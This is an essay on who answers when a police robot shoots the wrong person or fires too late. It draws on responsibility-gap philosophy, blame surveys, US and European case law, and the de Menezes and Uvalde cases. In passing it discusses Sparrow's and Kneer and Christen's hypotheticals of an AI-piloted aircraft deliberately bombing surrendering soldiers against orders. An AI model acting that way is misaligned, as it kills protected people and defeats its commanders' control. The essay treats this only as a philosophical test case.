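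States have mostly discussed the subject under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which covers armed conflict. Its review conference ended in Geneva in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that governments instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries supported binding rules, the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, and the convention's 128 parties can act only by consensus.

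Even a binding agreement might not help the man in the pharmacy. The convention does not apply to isolated acts of violence outside armed conflict, so a new protocol to it would probably not cover ordinary policing unless states widened its scope. For now, the limits on an autonomous police robot have to come from the general law on the right to life and from each country's own rules. In the United States, the ACLU said in 2016 that the country was "far from ready to contemplate" force by fully autonomous police robots. Most of the American rules adopted since then concern drones or remotely operated robots, and a city that bans neither could be considering fully autonomous ones sooner than it expects.

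## Who answers for a wrong shot

In ending B, the robot kills a man who had caught a fainting woman and was trying to phone for help. His family will want to know who is responsible. A rule on who may fire does not settle that, because several people contributed to the shot and each may have had a good reason.

### Causing a death, deserving blame and having to explain

"Responsible" can mean four things here. Someone may have caused the death. He may be to blame for it, meaning he did wrong without an adequate excuse. He may be legally liable, so that a court can punish him or make him pay. Or he may be answerable, meaning he owes others an explanation and justification of his decision.

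The caller who reported a gun helped cause the death, but if he made an honest mistake he is not to blame. A city may have to pay the dead man's family even though no officer deserves punishment. *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) gives an example of someone who is answerable but perhaps not to blame. A mountain rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is risky, and the climber and one ranger die. The commander may have decided well, but he still has to explain why he took the risk.

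Several people can each be fully a cause of the same death. Douer and Meyer describe a measure that scores each person 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before his own action made the difference. If the handler will fire only with the commander's approval, both score 1, since either could have stopped the shot alone. Suppose the commander has reports of a gun from the caller and from the officer at the window, and either report would have been enough for him to approve the shot. Each report would have made the difference only without the other, so the caller and the officer score ½ each. The four scores add up to 3 because the measure does not divide a fixed total between people, so finding a second culprit does not by itself reduce the first one's score.

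### Ending B with four different deciders

If the commander decides, he knows that a caller reported a gun and perhaps that the man is ignoring the negotiator. He could have prevented the death by asking the handler whether he could see a gun, because the handler would have said that he could see something dark. The handler also caused the death by firing on the commander's order, and he shares the blame if he kept his doubt to himself.

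A handler who decides for himself has the best view of the object, and could have moved the robot, waited or listened to what the woman was saying. Whether he is to blame depends on how dangerous waiting seemed. If he had strong evidence of a gun and saw the man raise the object towards her head, he may have made a reasonable decision and still killed an innocent man.

If the officer at the window decides whether to fire, the handler is relying on someone with a worse view of the object. But the officer may have heard the woman say that the man was helping her. If so, he could have prevented the death by passing that on.

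Now suppose the robot fires without a person authorising the shot. Its release condition is that the hostage-taker raises a gun to the hostage's head, but it fires when he lifts his phone to his ear beside her. The people who could have prevented this did their work weeks or months earlier: engineers who may have known how often the software misidentified phones as guns, officials who bought it, and an officer who switched it on.

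| Who decides | Caused the death | To blame | Legally liable | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Yes, with the handler | If he treated the caller's report as fact | Possibly, for his own order | Yes, for approving a shot at a man he could not see |
| Handler | Yes | If he could safely have waited or looked again | Possibly, if his mistake was unreasonable | Yes, for what he saw and why he fired |
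| Officer at the window | Yes, with the handler | If he presented a guess as a sighting | Possibly, if he directed the shot | Yes, for what he reported and decided |
| Robot | Yes, as did whoever switched it on | Not the robot. The officer, officials or maker, if they ignored a known fault | Not the robot. Possibly the officer, the city or the maker | Not the robot. The officer who switched it on and the officials who approved its use |

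If everyone involved in a wrong shot took reasonable care, nobody is to blame for it. This can happen with an ordinary rifle too, but some philosophers think autonomous robots create a new and worse version of the problem.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that the maker or operator of a machine that learns cannot predict its behaviour, and so cannot fairly be responsible for it. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who should answer if an autonomous weapon commits what would normally be a war crime. In his example, an aircraft flown by an artificial intelligence deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. For the pharmacy, the argument would run:

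1. A person is responsible for a death only if he had enough control over it.
2. Neither the programmer nor the commander controls what an autonomous robot decides.
3. The robot cannot be responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
4. So when such a robot decides to kill the wrong man, nobody may be responsible.

Sparrow adds that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths it causes, and concludes that armies must not use these weapons. He argues that the programmer is not responsible by comparing them to a parent, who is not responsible for what a child does after leaving home. His conclusion is at least as plausible for police, who owe the public an account of every killing.

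That comparison fits ending B badly. Sparrow stipulates that his aircraft makes no targeting error and bombs the soldiers for its own reasons, but the pharmacy robot mistakes a phone for a gun. Engineers can measure how often software makes this mistake, even if they cannot predict when it will happen next.

Himmelreich rejects the second premise even for mistakes that nobody can predict individually. On his strict definition, a commander controls an outcome if it would occur in every relevantly similar situation in which he gave the order, and in none in which he did not. The commander who deploys the robot controls whether a particular man faces the risk of a mistaken shot, though not whether the robot shoots him, because it might have held fire in slightly better light. Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who operates a machine that randomly kills one of two victims. Nobody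 would excuse the killer on the grounds that he could not choose which one died.

This reply refutes the claim that nobody is responsible for anything, but it may not satisfy the dead man's family. The commander would have taken the same risk if the robot had happened to recognise the phone. If he is responsible only for taking the risk, it seems nobody is responsible for the death itself. Himmelreich accepts something close to this, but says the commander can still owe the family an explanation and perhaps an apology. Other philosophers hold people responsible for how their risks turn out, or trace responsibility back to an earlier decision they controlled. On those views the commander can be responsible for the death, but they require giving up the first premise in its simple form.

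To be blamed, the commander must also have known about the risk or been able to find out about it. If the maker hid tests in which the software repeatedly mistook phones for guns, the maker bears most of the blame.

Another way to close the gap is to decide, before anyone switches the robot on, who will answer for what it does. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, thinks the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. A police chief could similarly sign a statement before each deployment agreeing to explain any death in public, and the city could agree to compensate the family without a lawsuit.

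A signature can make the chief answerable for a death without making him guilty of it. It would be unfair to imprison him for a death he could not have prevented, whatever he had signed. The proposal therefore gives the family someone to question and someone to pay them, which may be most of what they need, but it cannot guarantee that anyone deserves punishment.

A gap in blame might also be acceptable if robots wrongly killed fewer people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that handlers wrongly kill five people in every 1,000 incidents and somebody is to blame each time, whereas robots would wrongly kill one and nobody would be to blame. It is hard to believe that the police should accept four more innocent deaths so that somebody can be punished. But this reply works only if robots would kill fewer innocent people, and there is no evidence yet that they would.

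### Remote control and the moral crumple zone

The gap argument concerns autonomous robots. In *Op-ed: On Robot-delivered Bombs*, Scherer (2016) argues that a remotely operated robot creates no such gap. A person controlled every significant movement of the robot in Dallas, so legal liability was the same as if the operator had walked over and placed the bomb himself. Scherer compares the detonation command to a sniper pulling a trigger.

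Scherer is right that somebody pressed the button, but that person may not have made the decision. Edwards (2016) reports in *When Can Police Use a 'Bomb Robot' to Kill a Suspect?* that, after Dallas, Asaro asked who was controlling the bomb and who was controlling the robot. Answering both questions would still not identify who decided, because Brown had approved the bomb from elsewhere.

People may also be too quick to blame the person who pressed the button. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame a human operator who had little control over a failing automated system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

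Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators relied on an indirect reading, which was wrong. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had known about trouble with the pipes for weeks and kept the reactor running. Designers had also built a control room that misled the operators.

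Elish also discusses a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez had been looking at her phone instead of the road, so the case is not a pure crumple zone. But Uber's engineers had also stopped the car from braking hard in an emergency, and only Vasquez got a criminal record.

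The handler in the pharmacy could easily end up in the same position. If he fires because the commander says that another officer has confirmed a gun, and the gun turns out to be a phone, people will ask him the next day why he could not tell the difference. Douer and Meyer describe "double binds" in which a person has the duty to prevent a bad outcome but not the power to do so. A handler is in a double bind if he may not refuse to fire or has no time to check what he has heard.

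Elish's idea can also be used too easily as an excuse. A handler who fired despite a clear view of a phone, or without looking, is not a victim of the system just because other people also made mistakes.

### How people assign blame

Many people blame machines, even though philosophers may agree that nobody can sensibly do so. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Magar and Scheutz (2019) ran three surveys about a military dilemma. A human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an artificial intelligence had to choose between launching a missile at a terrorist compound, endangering a child, and cancelling the strike, risking a terrorist attack.

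Of the respondents, 72% were comfortable making moral judgements about the artificial intelligence, and 51% about the autonomous drone. Those respondents thought that humans and machines should follow the same norms, but blamed them differently depending on the decision each had made. Malle and his colleagues suggest that people see a human pilot as part of a chain of command, which can help justify his choice, and are less inclined to see a machine that way. If so, a jury might more readily excuse a handler for firing on a commander's approval than a robot for doing the same.

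Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, summarise further research and again conclude that people apply the same norms to humans and machines. But we can't infer from this how much they will blame the people behind the machine.

Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested that with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. All of them read that a General Smith had sent an aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot had bombed surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot was human in some versions and an artificial intelligence in others. Participants rated responsibility from 1 to 7.

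| Compared with the human-pilot story, in the robot-pilot story | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Pilot's moral responsibility was lower | 0.89 |
| General's moral responsibility was higher | 0.65 |
| Average for pilot and general together was about the same | 0.16, not statistically significant |

Readers judged the bombing about equally wrong in both stories. They moved some of the responsibility from the pilot to the general, but on average still rated the robot's responsibility above the midpoint of the scale. In Japan, the robot's rating was too close to the midpoint to tell whether it was above or below.

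Kneer and Christen conclude that people partly excuse those higher up the chain of command who work with a machine, but their own figures show the opposite for the general. Readers still held him less responsible for sending a robot than they held a human pilot for dropping the bomb, so some responsibility did seem to move from people to the machine. They also cite a 2022 study by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, in which superiors escaped punishment more easily when they delegated a task to a machine than to a person.

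These experiments are an imperfect guide to ending B. Kneer and Christen's pilot commits a deliberate crime against the general's orders, whereas the pharmacy robot makes a mistake while doing what its commander wanted. The experiments also did not include a remote operator. But they give a police department good reason not to announce that "the robot made a mistake", because many people would accept that as an answer.

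### Lawsuits and prosecutions in the United States

Section 1983, a federal law, lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. The dead man's family could sue the handler, but under *Graham* a reasonable mistake about a gun does not violate the Fourth Amendment. The family would have to show that no reasonable officer would have fired.

Even then, the handler might have qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. In *Kisela v. Hughes* (2018), police in Tucson, Arizona, found Amy Hughes holding a kitchen knife about six feet from her housemate. Hughes did not drop the knife when told to, and an officer shot her four times. She survived. The Supreme Court gave the officer immunity without deciding whether the shooting was lawful. The case is uncomfortably close to ending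 B, because the housemate the officer was protecting said she had never felt in danger.

No court has decided a case exactly like the pharmacy one, so the handler could argue that the law on robots was unclear. It is better to treat the robot, as Wanebo does, as an extension of the officer controlling it. Courts could then rely on earlier cases about rifles and pistols, and the robot's novelty would not help the handler.

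If the robot is autonomous, perhaps no officer decided to shoot this man. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), police had blocked a road with a lorry, and a fleeing driver crashed into it and died. The Supreme Court held that the police had seized him, because they had stopped him by the means they had set up to stop him. This reasoning suggests that officers who deploy a robot to shoot hostage-takers could hardly claim that the shot was not their act.

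Under *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), officials are liable only for their own misconduct. A commander who orders the shot can be liable for the order, as in *Harris v. Roderick*, but is not liable merely for outranking the handler. A city is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation, which can include a serious failure to train its officers. Cities cannot claim qualified immunity, so a family may do better to sue the city over the policy that put the robot in the pharmacy than to sue the officer who fired it.

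A hostage shot by accident may have a weaker constitutional claim than the hostage-taker. In *Landol-Rivera v. Cruz Cosme* (1990), police shot a hostage while trying to stop the robber who had taken him. A federal appeals court held that the police had not seized the hostage, because they had not meant to stop him. His other constitutional claim also failed, because he could not show the extreme indifference it required. This seems backwards, since the police came to save the hostage.

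Criminal convictions are harder to obtain. Federal prosecutors generally have to prove that an officer violated someone's rights wilfully, and an honest mistake is not wilful. State prosecutors can charge manslaughter or negligence, as they did with Aledda in North Miami. In 1997, Idaho prosecutors charged Lon Horiuchi with involuntary manslaughter for killing Vicki Weaver at Ruby Ridge. He claimed immunity as a federal officer, but a federal appeals court ruled six to five that the prosecution could continue. A new county prosecutor then dropped the case. The federal government had already paid the Weaver family $3.1 million without admitting wrongdoing.

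The family could also sue the robot's maker. In most states they would have to show that the maker designed or built it defectively, or failed to warn about a danger. A software company that knew its product confused phones with guns and told no one would face a serious risk of liability. A company that sold its software as an alarm for people to check could reply that the police misused it by connecting it to a weapon. In the European Union, a new product liability directive expressly covers software in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it does not make the police liable for how they use the robot.

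### The duty to investigate in Europe

Under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state whose officers kill someone must investigate effectively, even if the family never sues. The investigators must be independent of the people involved, act promptly and involve the family. They must also be able to establish whether the force was justified and who was responsible, though the duty does not guarantee a conviction.

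*Armani Da Silva* concerned the death of Jean Charles de Menezes in London in July 2005. Surveillance officers were looking for a man who had tried to blow up an Underground train the day before. De Menezes, a Brazilian electrician, lived in a block of flats linked to the suspect, and the officers followed him to Stockwell station. The commander, Cressida Dick, was in a control room and could not see him. She ordered officers to stop him from getting on a train. Two firearms officers, who believed colleagues had identified him as a bomber, shot him dead.

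Prosecutors charged no individual officer. In 2007 a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police as an organisation of breaking health and safety law, and the judge fined it £175,000. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2016, by thirteen votes to four, that the United Kingdom had met its duty to investigate and hold people to account.

The health and safety fine put the blame largely where it belonged, on an organisation that had let doubtful information reach armed men as if it were nearly certain, even though a fine sounds like an inadequate response to a killing. Convicting the two men who fired might have satisfied the public more, but people might then have learned less about what went wrong.

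### The strike that killed Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto

In January 2015, an American drone strike near Pakistan's border with Afghanistan killed two hostages held by al-Qaeda: Warren Weinstein, an American aid contractor, and Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian aid worker. The covert counterterrorism operation was very different from a police siege, but the people who approved the strike were far away and believed the compound contained only militants.

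President Obama announced the deaths that April. He said that hundreds of hours of surveillance had shown no sign of civilians. He apologised to the families and said, "I take full responsibility for all our counterterrorism operations". According to press reports, analysts had counted four people in the compound and then watched others carry six bodies out of it.

Obama made himself only partly answerable. His government did not publicly identify anyone who had made a mistake, so outsiders could not tell whether anyone was to blame or careful people had been wrong. It later paid Lo Porto's family about €1.2 million as a gift, without accepting legal liability.

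The president could choose whether to give even this limited explanation. Faisal bin Ali Jaber, a Yemeni engineer, sued the United States over a 2012 drone strike that killed his brother-in-law and nephew. He asked the court to declare the strike unlawful, and wanted an apology rather than money. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2017 because it thought judges should not review such a decision.

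The strike shows the danger of an open-ended promise to take responsibility. A police chief who says "I take full responsibility" but keeps the video secret tells the dead man's family very little. Accepting responsibility in advance means much more if it includes a duty to disclose what the decision-makers saw and said.

### What an inquiry would need

An inquiry into ending B would need both the robot's recording and the video as it appeared on the handler's screen. The recording might clearly show a phone, while the handler saw a blurred picture that froze for a second. Investigators who had only the robot's recording could blame him for ignoring a phone he never saw.

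They would also need the link log, with times from a single clock. Suppose the phone comes into clear view at 3:04:10.0, the picture takes 0.3 seconds to reach the handler, and he presses the trigger at 3:04:10.2. In the robot's recording, he would appear to have fired after the phone was visible, but the log would show that he fired a tenth of a second before he could have seen it.

Investigators should also have recordings of the emergency call and radio traffic, the exact words of the authorisation and release condition, and a log of who held the controls. If software marked the man as armed, they need its version, settings and test results, and a record of what it displayed. For an autonomous robot, these records may be the only evidence of why it fired.

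The department should not hold the only copy of a robot's recordings and logs. A surveillance officer assigned to film people leaving de Menezes's building missed him because the officer was relieving himself. At the inquest, another officer admitted deleting a line from his notes suggesting that Dick was at first willing to let de Menezes onto the Underground. After Ruby Ridge, FBI official Michael Kahoe went to prison for destroying an internal critique of the operation. A robot can automatically send its recordings and logs to an independent body before anyone knows whether the person shot was armed.

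## Who answers for a shot that came too late

In ending C, the man shoots the woman while the handler is still waiting for approval to fire. The gunman is most to blame for her death, but her family will also want to know why nobody stopped him. It is not enough for the people whose job was to protect her to say that they didn't kill her.

### When a delay is a wrong

Police cannot save every hostage, so a death after a delay may be only a misfortune. Someone is plausibly to blame for the delay if four conditions hold:

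- He had a duty to protect the hostage.
- He had a lawful chance to act.
- He knew that he had it, or would have known if he had taken reasonable care.
- Acting would have given her a real prospect of survival.

An officer who takes charge of a siege has the duty, but a customer who happens to be carrying a pistol probably does not, at least if using it would risk his own life.

A handler is at fault for not firing only if the shot would have been lawful at the time. If the hostage-taker was talking calmly and had just asked for a phone, a shot would have failed the necessity test. The handler then did nothing wrong by holding fire, even if the man killed the hostage a minute later.

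The condition that the commander knew of the handler's request must also count as met if he missed the request through carelessness. Otherwise he could escape blame by switching off his radio.

A real prospect is harder to define. In the original threshold example, which uses invented numbers, if the man is a real attacker and nobody fires, 50 women die in 100 such incidents. If the robot had fired in those 50 incidents, the man would still have killed about 10 of the women and the shot would have killed two or three by accident. An earlier shot would therefore have saved about three quarters of the women who died.

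Suppose the man has a gun to the woman's head and the handler has a poor angle, so firing would reduce the man's chance of killing her only from 90% to 50%. Of the women who died in such cases, an earlier shot would have saved about 39%. A court that asked whether the delay "more likely than not" caused her death would have to say no. But a handler who gives up a 39% chance of saving someone has surely done something wrong if the other conditions hold, so "real prospect" should not mean "better than even".

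### Four reasons for a late shot

Who should answer for the woman's death depends on why the shot was late.

Suppose a handler with standing authority sees the man raise a pistol to the hostage's head and hesitates. The 0.8 seconds he takes to react don't count as hesitation, nor does the time he spends checking that she is out of the line of fire. If he freezes for ten seconds, he has to explain himself, but his department also has to explain why it gave him the controls if it never tested him under pressure. If he held back because his trainers wrongly taught him to wait for the man to shoot first, they are more to blame than he is.

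In another version, a rule requires the commander's approval. The handler asks at once and the commander approves eight seconds later, but the man shoots her after five. Neither officer was careless, so the people who wrote the rule, such as the police chief, and any politicians who approved it must answer for the delay. They are not necessarily to blame, because the same rule might have saved the man in ending B. But they should be able to show that they weighed the hostages who might die because of the rule against the innocent people it might save. They should also explain why it made no exception for a gun at someone's head.

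The handler could perhaps have broken the rule, but blaming him for obeying it would be harsh. If the commander alone could unlock the weapon, the handler had no choice, and the officials who chose the lock have to defend it.

A shot may also come too late because the commander is out of reach. For example, he may be briefing the mayor with his radio off when the handler asks for approval. The commander is to blame if he left without handing over to a deputy. The department is responsible if it had no deputy, or never told the handler what to do when nobody replied. The handler has done too little if he asked once and did not try to reach anyone else.

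Finally, the link may fail just as the hostage-taker raises the gun. A robot should hold fire when it loses contact, so any blame lies with the people who made, bought or deployed it. The official who bought it is to blame if he knew that the signal dropped behind concrete walls and did not pay for a second channel. The maker is to blame if it hid that fault. The commander has to explain why no officer with a rifle was in position. If the police had tested the link and provided a backup, and both the link and the backup failed, the hostage's death may be nobody's fault.

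These versions may look the same to her family because the robot did not fire in any of them. Investigators would need the link log and the radio recordings to tell them apart.

### American law and the duty to protect

American constitutional law gives the woman's family little basis for a claim. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), county social workers in Wisconsin had recorded signs that a man was abusing his young son, Joshua DeShaney, but left the boy with him. The father then beat Joshua so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution's due process clause restrains what the state does to people but does not generally oblige it to protect them from each other. The main exception is for people the state has taken into custody.

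In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the Supreme Court held that Jessica Gonzales had no constitutional right to have police enforce a restraining order against her estranged husband, even though a Colorado statute directed them to use "every reasonable means" to enforce such orders. He had taken their three daughters in June 1999. She contacted the police in Castle Rock, Colorado, repeatedly that evening and into the night, but they made no serious effort to find the girls. Before dawn he drove to the police station and opened fire. Officers killed him and found the girls' bodies in his truck. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights found in 2011 that the United States had failed to protect the family, but its findings do not bind American courts.

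The exception in *DeShaney* for people in state custody would not help a hostage, because the hostage-taker is holding her, not the state. Many federal appeals courts recognise another exception when officials create or increase the danger. Her family might use it if the robot's arrival frightened the man into putting the gun to her head, but not if the commander was merely slow. They could also sue for negligence under state law, though many states protect officers from such claims.

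The family of the man in ending B can at least argue that the police violated his constitutional rights by shooting him, but the family of the woman in ending C probably has no constitutional claim, even if the commander had forgotten to turn on his radio.

### European law and the duty to protect

The European Court of Human Rights set out a duty to protect in *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), a case in which a teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, wounded him and killed his father. The court said that a state violates the right to life if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life from someone else's crime, and failed to take reasonable steps within their powers. It added that this duty must not place an impossible burden on the police. The court found no violation of the right to life because the family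 could not point to a stage at which the police knew or should have known of such a risk.

The police in ending C plainly know of such a risk, so the dispute would be about whether their steps were reasonable. In later cases the court has said that a family need only show that the authorities failed to take reasonable measures with a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm, not that the victim would otherwise have lived. That test would cover the woman with the 39% chance.

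*Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011) concerned the Moscow theatre siege. Gunmen with explosives were holding more than 900 people, and the court accepted that the authorities could reasonably decide to use gas and storm the building. But it found that Russia had violated the right to life by planning poorly for the aftermath. The evacuation started late, the rescue services were badly coordinated, and there was too little medical help on site. A department that plans a robot's shot should therefore plan just as carefully for an ambulance crew to reach a wounded hostage.

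In *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017), the court considered the 2004 siege of a school in Beslan, where attackers took more than 1,000 hostages and over 330 people died. The authorities had known for days that terrorists were planning an attack in the area, probably on a school, around 1 September, but did too little to prevent it. During the siege, nobody had clear formal command. At the end, security forces used excessive force, firing tank guns, flame-throwers and grenade launchers while hostages were still in the building. The court found violations on all these points.

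### The 77 minutes in Uvalde

The shooting at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, shows how several kinds of delay can combine. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Critical Incident Review* (2024), the gunman entered the school at 11.33 a.m. on 24 May 2022, started shooting and went into two connected classrooms. Eleven officers were inside the school within three minutes. Five ran towards the gunfire, but shrapnel hit two officers and they all retreated to cover.

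After three attempts to approach the classrooms, officers began treating the gunman as a barricaded suspect. They cleared other rooms, tried to negotiate and called for more equipment. Yet within four minutes of the first officers' arrival, a dispatcher had confirmed that class was in session and reported calls from victims. The department concluded, CBS News reports, that police should never treat a shooter who can still reach victims as barricaded, and that the first officers must try to stop him with whatever equipment they have.

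Pete Arredondo, who ran the school district's small police force, became the commander in practice. He had discarded his radios on arrival, so he could communicate only by mobile phone or in person. The U.S. Department of Justice found that he repeatedly told officers to delay entering while they looked for keys and cleared other classrooms. He had some reason to clear those rooms, since rifle bullets could have hit the children inside. But nobody set up a command post, and many arriving officers wrongly believed that the gunman was dead or that Arredondo was in the room with him.

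At 12.21 p.m. the gunman fired four more shots. Officers moved up to the classroom doors, assumed they were locked, and went looking for keys again. Once they had working keys, they waited to see whether a sniper and a drone could find the gunman through the window so that the sniper could kill him. That failed, and they did not open a door until 12.48. The gunman died 77 minutes after the first officers arrived.

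The wait for the drone shows that remote equipment can delay a rescue. The drone gave officers one more thing to try before they took the risk of going in. A commander with an armed robot on its way could easily make the same mistake and hold back officers who are already at the door.

Three of the conditions for a culpable delay are easy to establish for the police as a whole. They had a duty to protect the children, could lawfully have entered, and had been told that victims were alive. As for the prospect of saving them, Courthouse News reported that Attorney General Merrick Garland said "lives would've been saved" if officers had followed accepted practice. It would be much harder to show that a particular child would have lived, or that a particular officer was to blame.

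### The prosecutions of Gonzales and Arredondo

Nearly 400 officers went to the school, and prosecutors charged two of them. Education Week (2026) notes that the district attorney has never explained why.

Adrian Gonzales, a school police officer, was the first to arrive. KSAT's *‘I’m just thankful’* (2026) reports that he faced 29 counts of child endangerment, one for each child killed or injured. Prosecutors said he had enough time and information to confront the gunman but ignored his active-shooter training. His lawyers said he never saw the gunman when he arrived and had helped evacuate children. On 21 January 2026, a jury acquitted him on every count.

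Levenson, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Jury clears former Uvalde police officer of child endangerment or abandonment charges*, call the Uvalde case only the second prosecution of a school police officer for failing to act during a shooting. The first followed the 2018 killings at a high school in Parkland, Florida. That officer stayed outside, and his lawyer argued he could not tell where the shots were coming from. The jury acquitted him too. Both defences disputed that the condition about knowledge was met. Juries do not give reasons, so we cannot be sure that this decided either case.

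Arredondo's case is different because it concerns more than an hour of decisions. Prosecutors accuse him of failing to follow the district's plan for an active shooter (The Independent, *Uvalde officer's acquittal shifts focus to the next case over police response*). He faces 10 counts and has pleaded not guilty. He says he followed his training and did not consider himself the incident commander (Margolin, Courts and Charalambous, 2026, *Trial of former Uvalde school police chief set for February*).

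The former Uvalde school police chief's claim that he was not in command should do little to excuse him morally. If it did, a senior officer could avoid responsibility for a disaster by never taking charge. His argument that other people share the blame is stronger. ABC News' *Former Uvalde school police chief's court appearance postponed due to Texas flooding* (2026) reports that he has sued to make 19 federal border officials testify, partly to show that he was not solely responsible for the delay. But their testimony would not clear him if he also contributed to the delay.

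The former Uvalde schools police chief has also argued that the gunman, not he, put the children in danger. A judge refused to dismiss the charges in December 2024 (Lathan, 2024, *Former Uvalde schools police chief loses bid to toss criminal charges*). As a moral claim, his argument would excuse nearly every failed rescue, because rescuers seldom create the danger. It is stronger as a defence against the criminal charge, because Texas law requires that the defendant's act or omission place a child in imminent danger, and these children were already in danger.

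In November 2026, Judge Sid Harle moved Pete Arredondo's trial to Corpus Christi, to start on 22 February 2027 (Rhodes, 2026, *Judge Sid Harle moves Pete Arredondo trial to Corpus Christi*). By December 2026, no jury had convicted anyone over the 77 minutes police took to confront the Uvalde gunman.

### What blame does to the next decision

After Gonzales's acquittal, the uncle of a nine-year-old victim asked what message it sent: "Wait for everybody to be killed?" He worries that police will wait if they face blame for wrong shots but not for late ones. But punishing delay could make them shoot too soon.

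Both worries make sense in theory. Imagine a handler who cares only about avoiding punishment. Let E be the penalty he expects for each innocent death he causes by firing, and D the penalty for each death he fails to prevent. In the notation of the earlier threshold formula, he will fire when

p(r − q)D > [(1 − p)m + k]E

With the original numbers, the ratio of the two penalties determines how sure he has to be that the man is a real attacker:

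| Penalty for a wrong shot compared with a late one | How sure he must be |
|---|---|
| More than eight times as heavy | He never fires |
| Three times as heavy | 92% |
| The same | 73% |
| One third as heavy | 45% |

At the top of the table, he lets the woman die even if he is certain about the man, because a shot might hit her by accident. At the bottom, he shoots a man who is more likely than not innocent.

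Handlers also care about the hostage, and there is little evidence about how much the threat of punishment changes what they do. The snipers at the Lindt Café were cautious because they thought a shot would be unlawful, which gives some support to the worry that fear of punishment delays shots. The delay at Uvalde is weaker evidence, because the officers there had come under fire and may have feared the gunman more than a court. A handler two kilometres away is in no danger from the gunman, so the prospect of blame may influence him more.

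Both American prosecutions for delay ended in acquittals, so there are no convictions yet against which to test the second worry. Education Week reports that Gonzales's lawyers told jurors a conviction would set a precedent. An officer who knew he could go to prison for standing outside might well rush in, which he is trained to do in an active shooting anyway. In the pharmacy, where the object may be a phone, the same fear could lead to an innocent man's death.

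Police departments can avoid much of this problem by punishing people for delays that have nothing to do with deciding whether to fire. A commander who risks losing his job for being out of reach has a reason to keep his radio on, but no extra reason to approve a doubtful shot. The same goes for punishing an official who ignores a faulty link. For the decision to fire, departments should demand as thorough an explanation for a late shot as for a wrong one, and punish only people who were reckless or did not try.

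### A handler who waits for a better look

Suppose the handler is 90% sure the man in the pharmacy is a real attacker. The man is about to turn, and in ten seconds the handler will be able to see what he is holding. If the man is a real attacker, there is a 2% chance he will kill the woman before then. The handler has standing authority, and its terms let him wait. He waits, and the man shoots her.

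In 1,000 incidents like this one, 900 of the men are real attackers, and at most 18 women die because the handler waits. The other 100 men are innocent, and firing at once would kill 90 of them. If the better look shows for certain whether the man is an attacker, waiting is clearly right, even though up to 18 handlers will have to live with having watched a woman die. Her handler owes her family an explanation, but he is not to blame for her death, because he followed a policy under which far fewer innocent people die.

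Following the rules does not always clear the handler of blame. Suppose he has seen the pistol clearly, negotiation has failed, and the hostage-taker is counting down from ten with the gun against the hostage's head. Under the standing authority, the handler "may" fire, so he breaks no rule by waiting for a sharper picture. But nothing the picture could show would change what he ought to do. If he has a clear shot and lets the countdown run out, he can fairly be blamed, because he had a duty to protect the hostage and no good reason left to wait.

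An inquiry should ask a handler what he was waiting to find out and whether it could have changed his decision. "I wanted to see whether it was a phone" is a good answer if he could not yet tell, but "I wanted to be certain" is not, because he might never have become certain.
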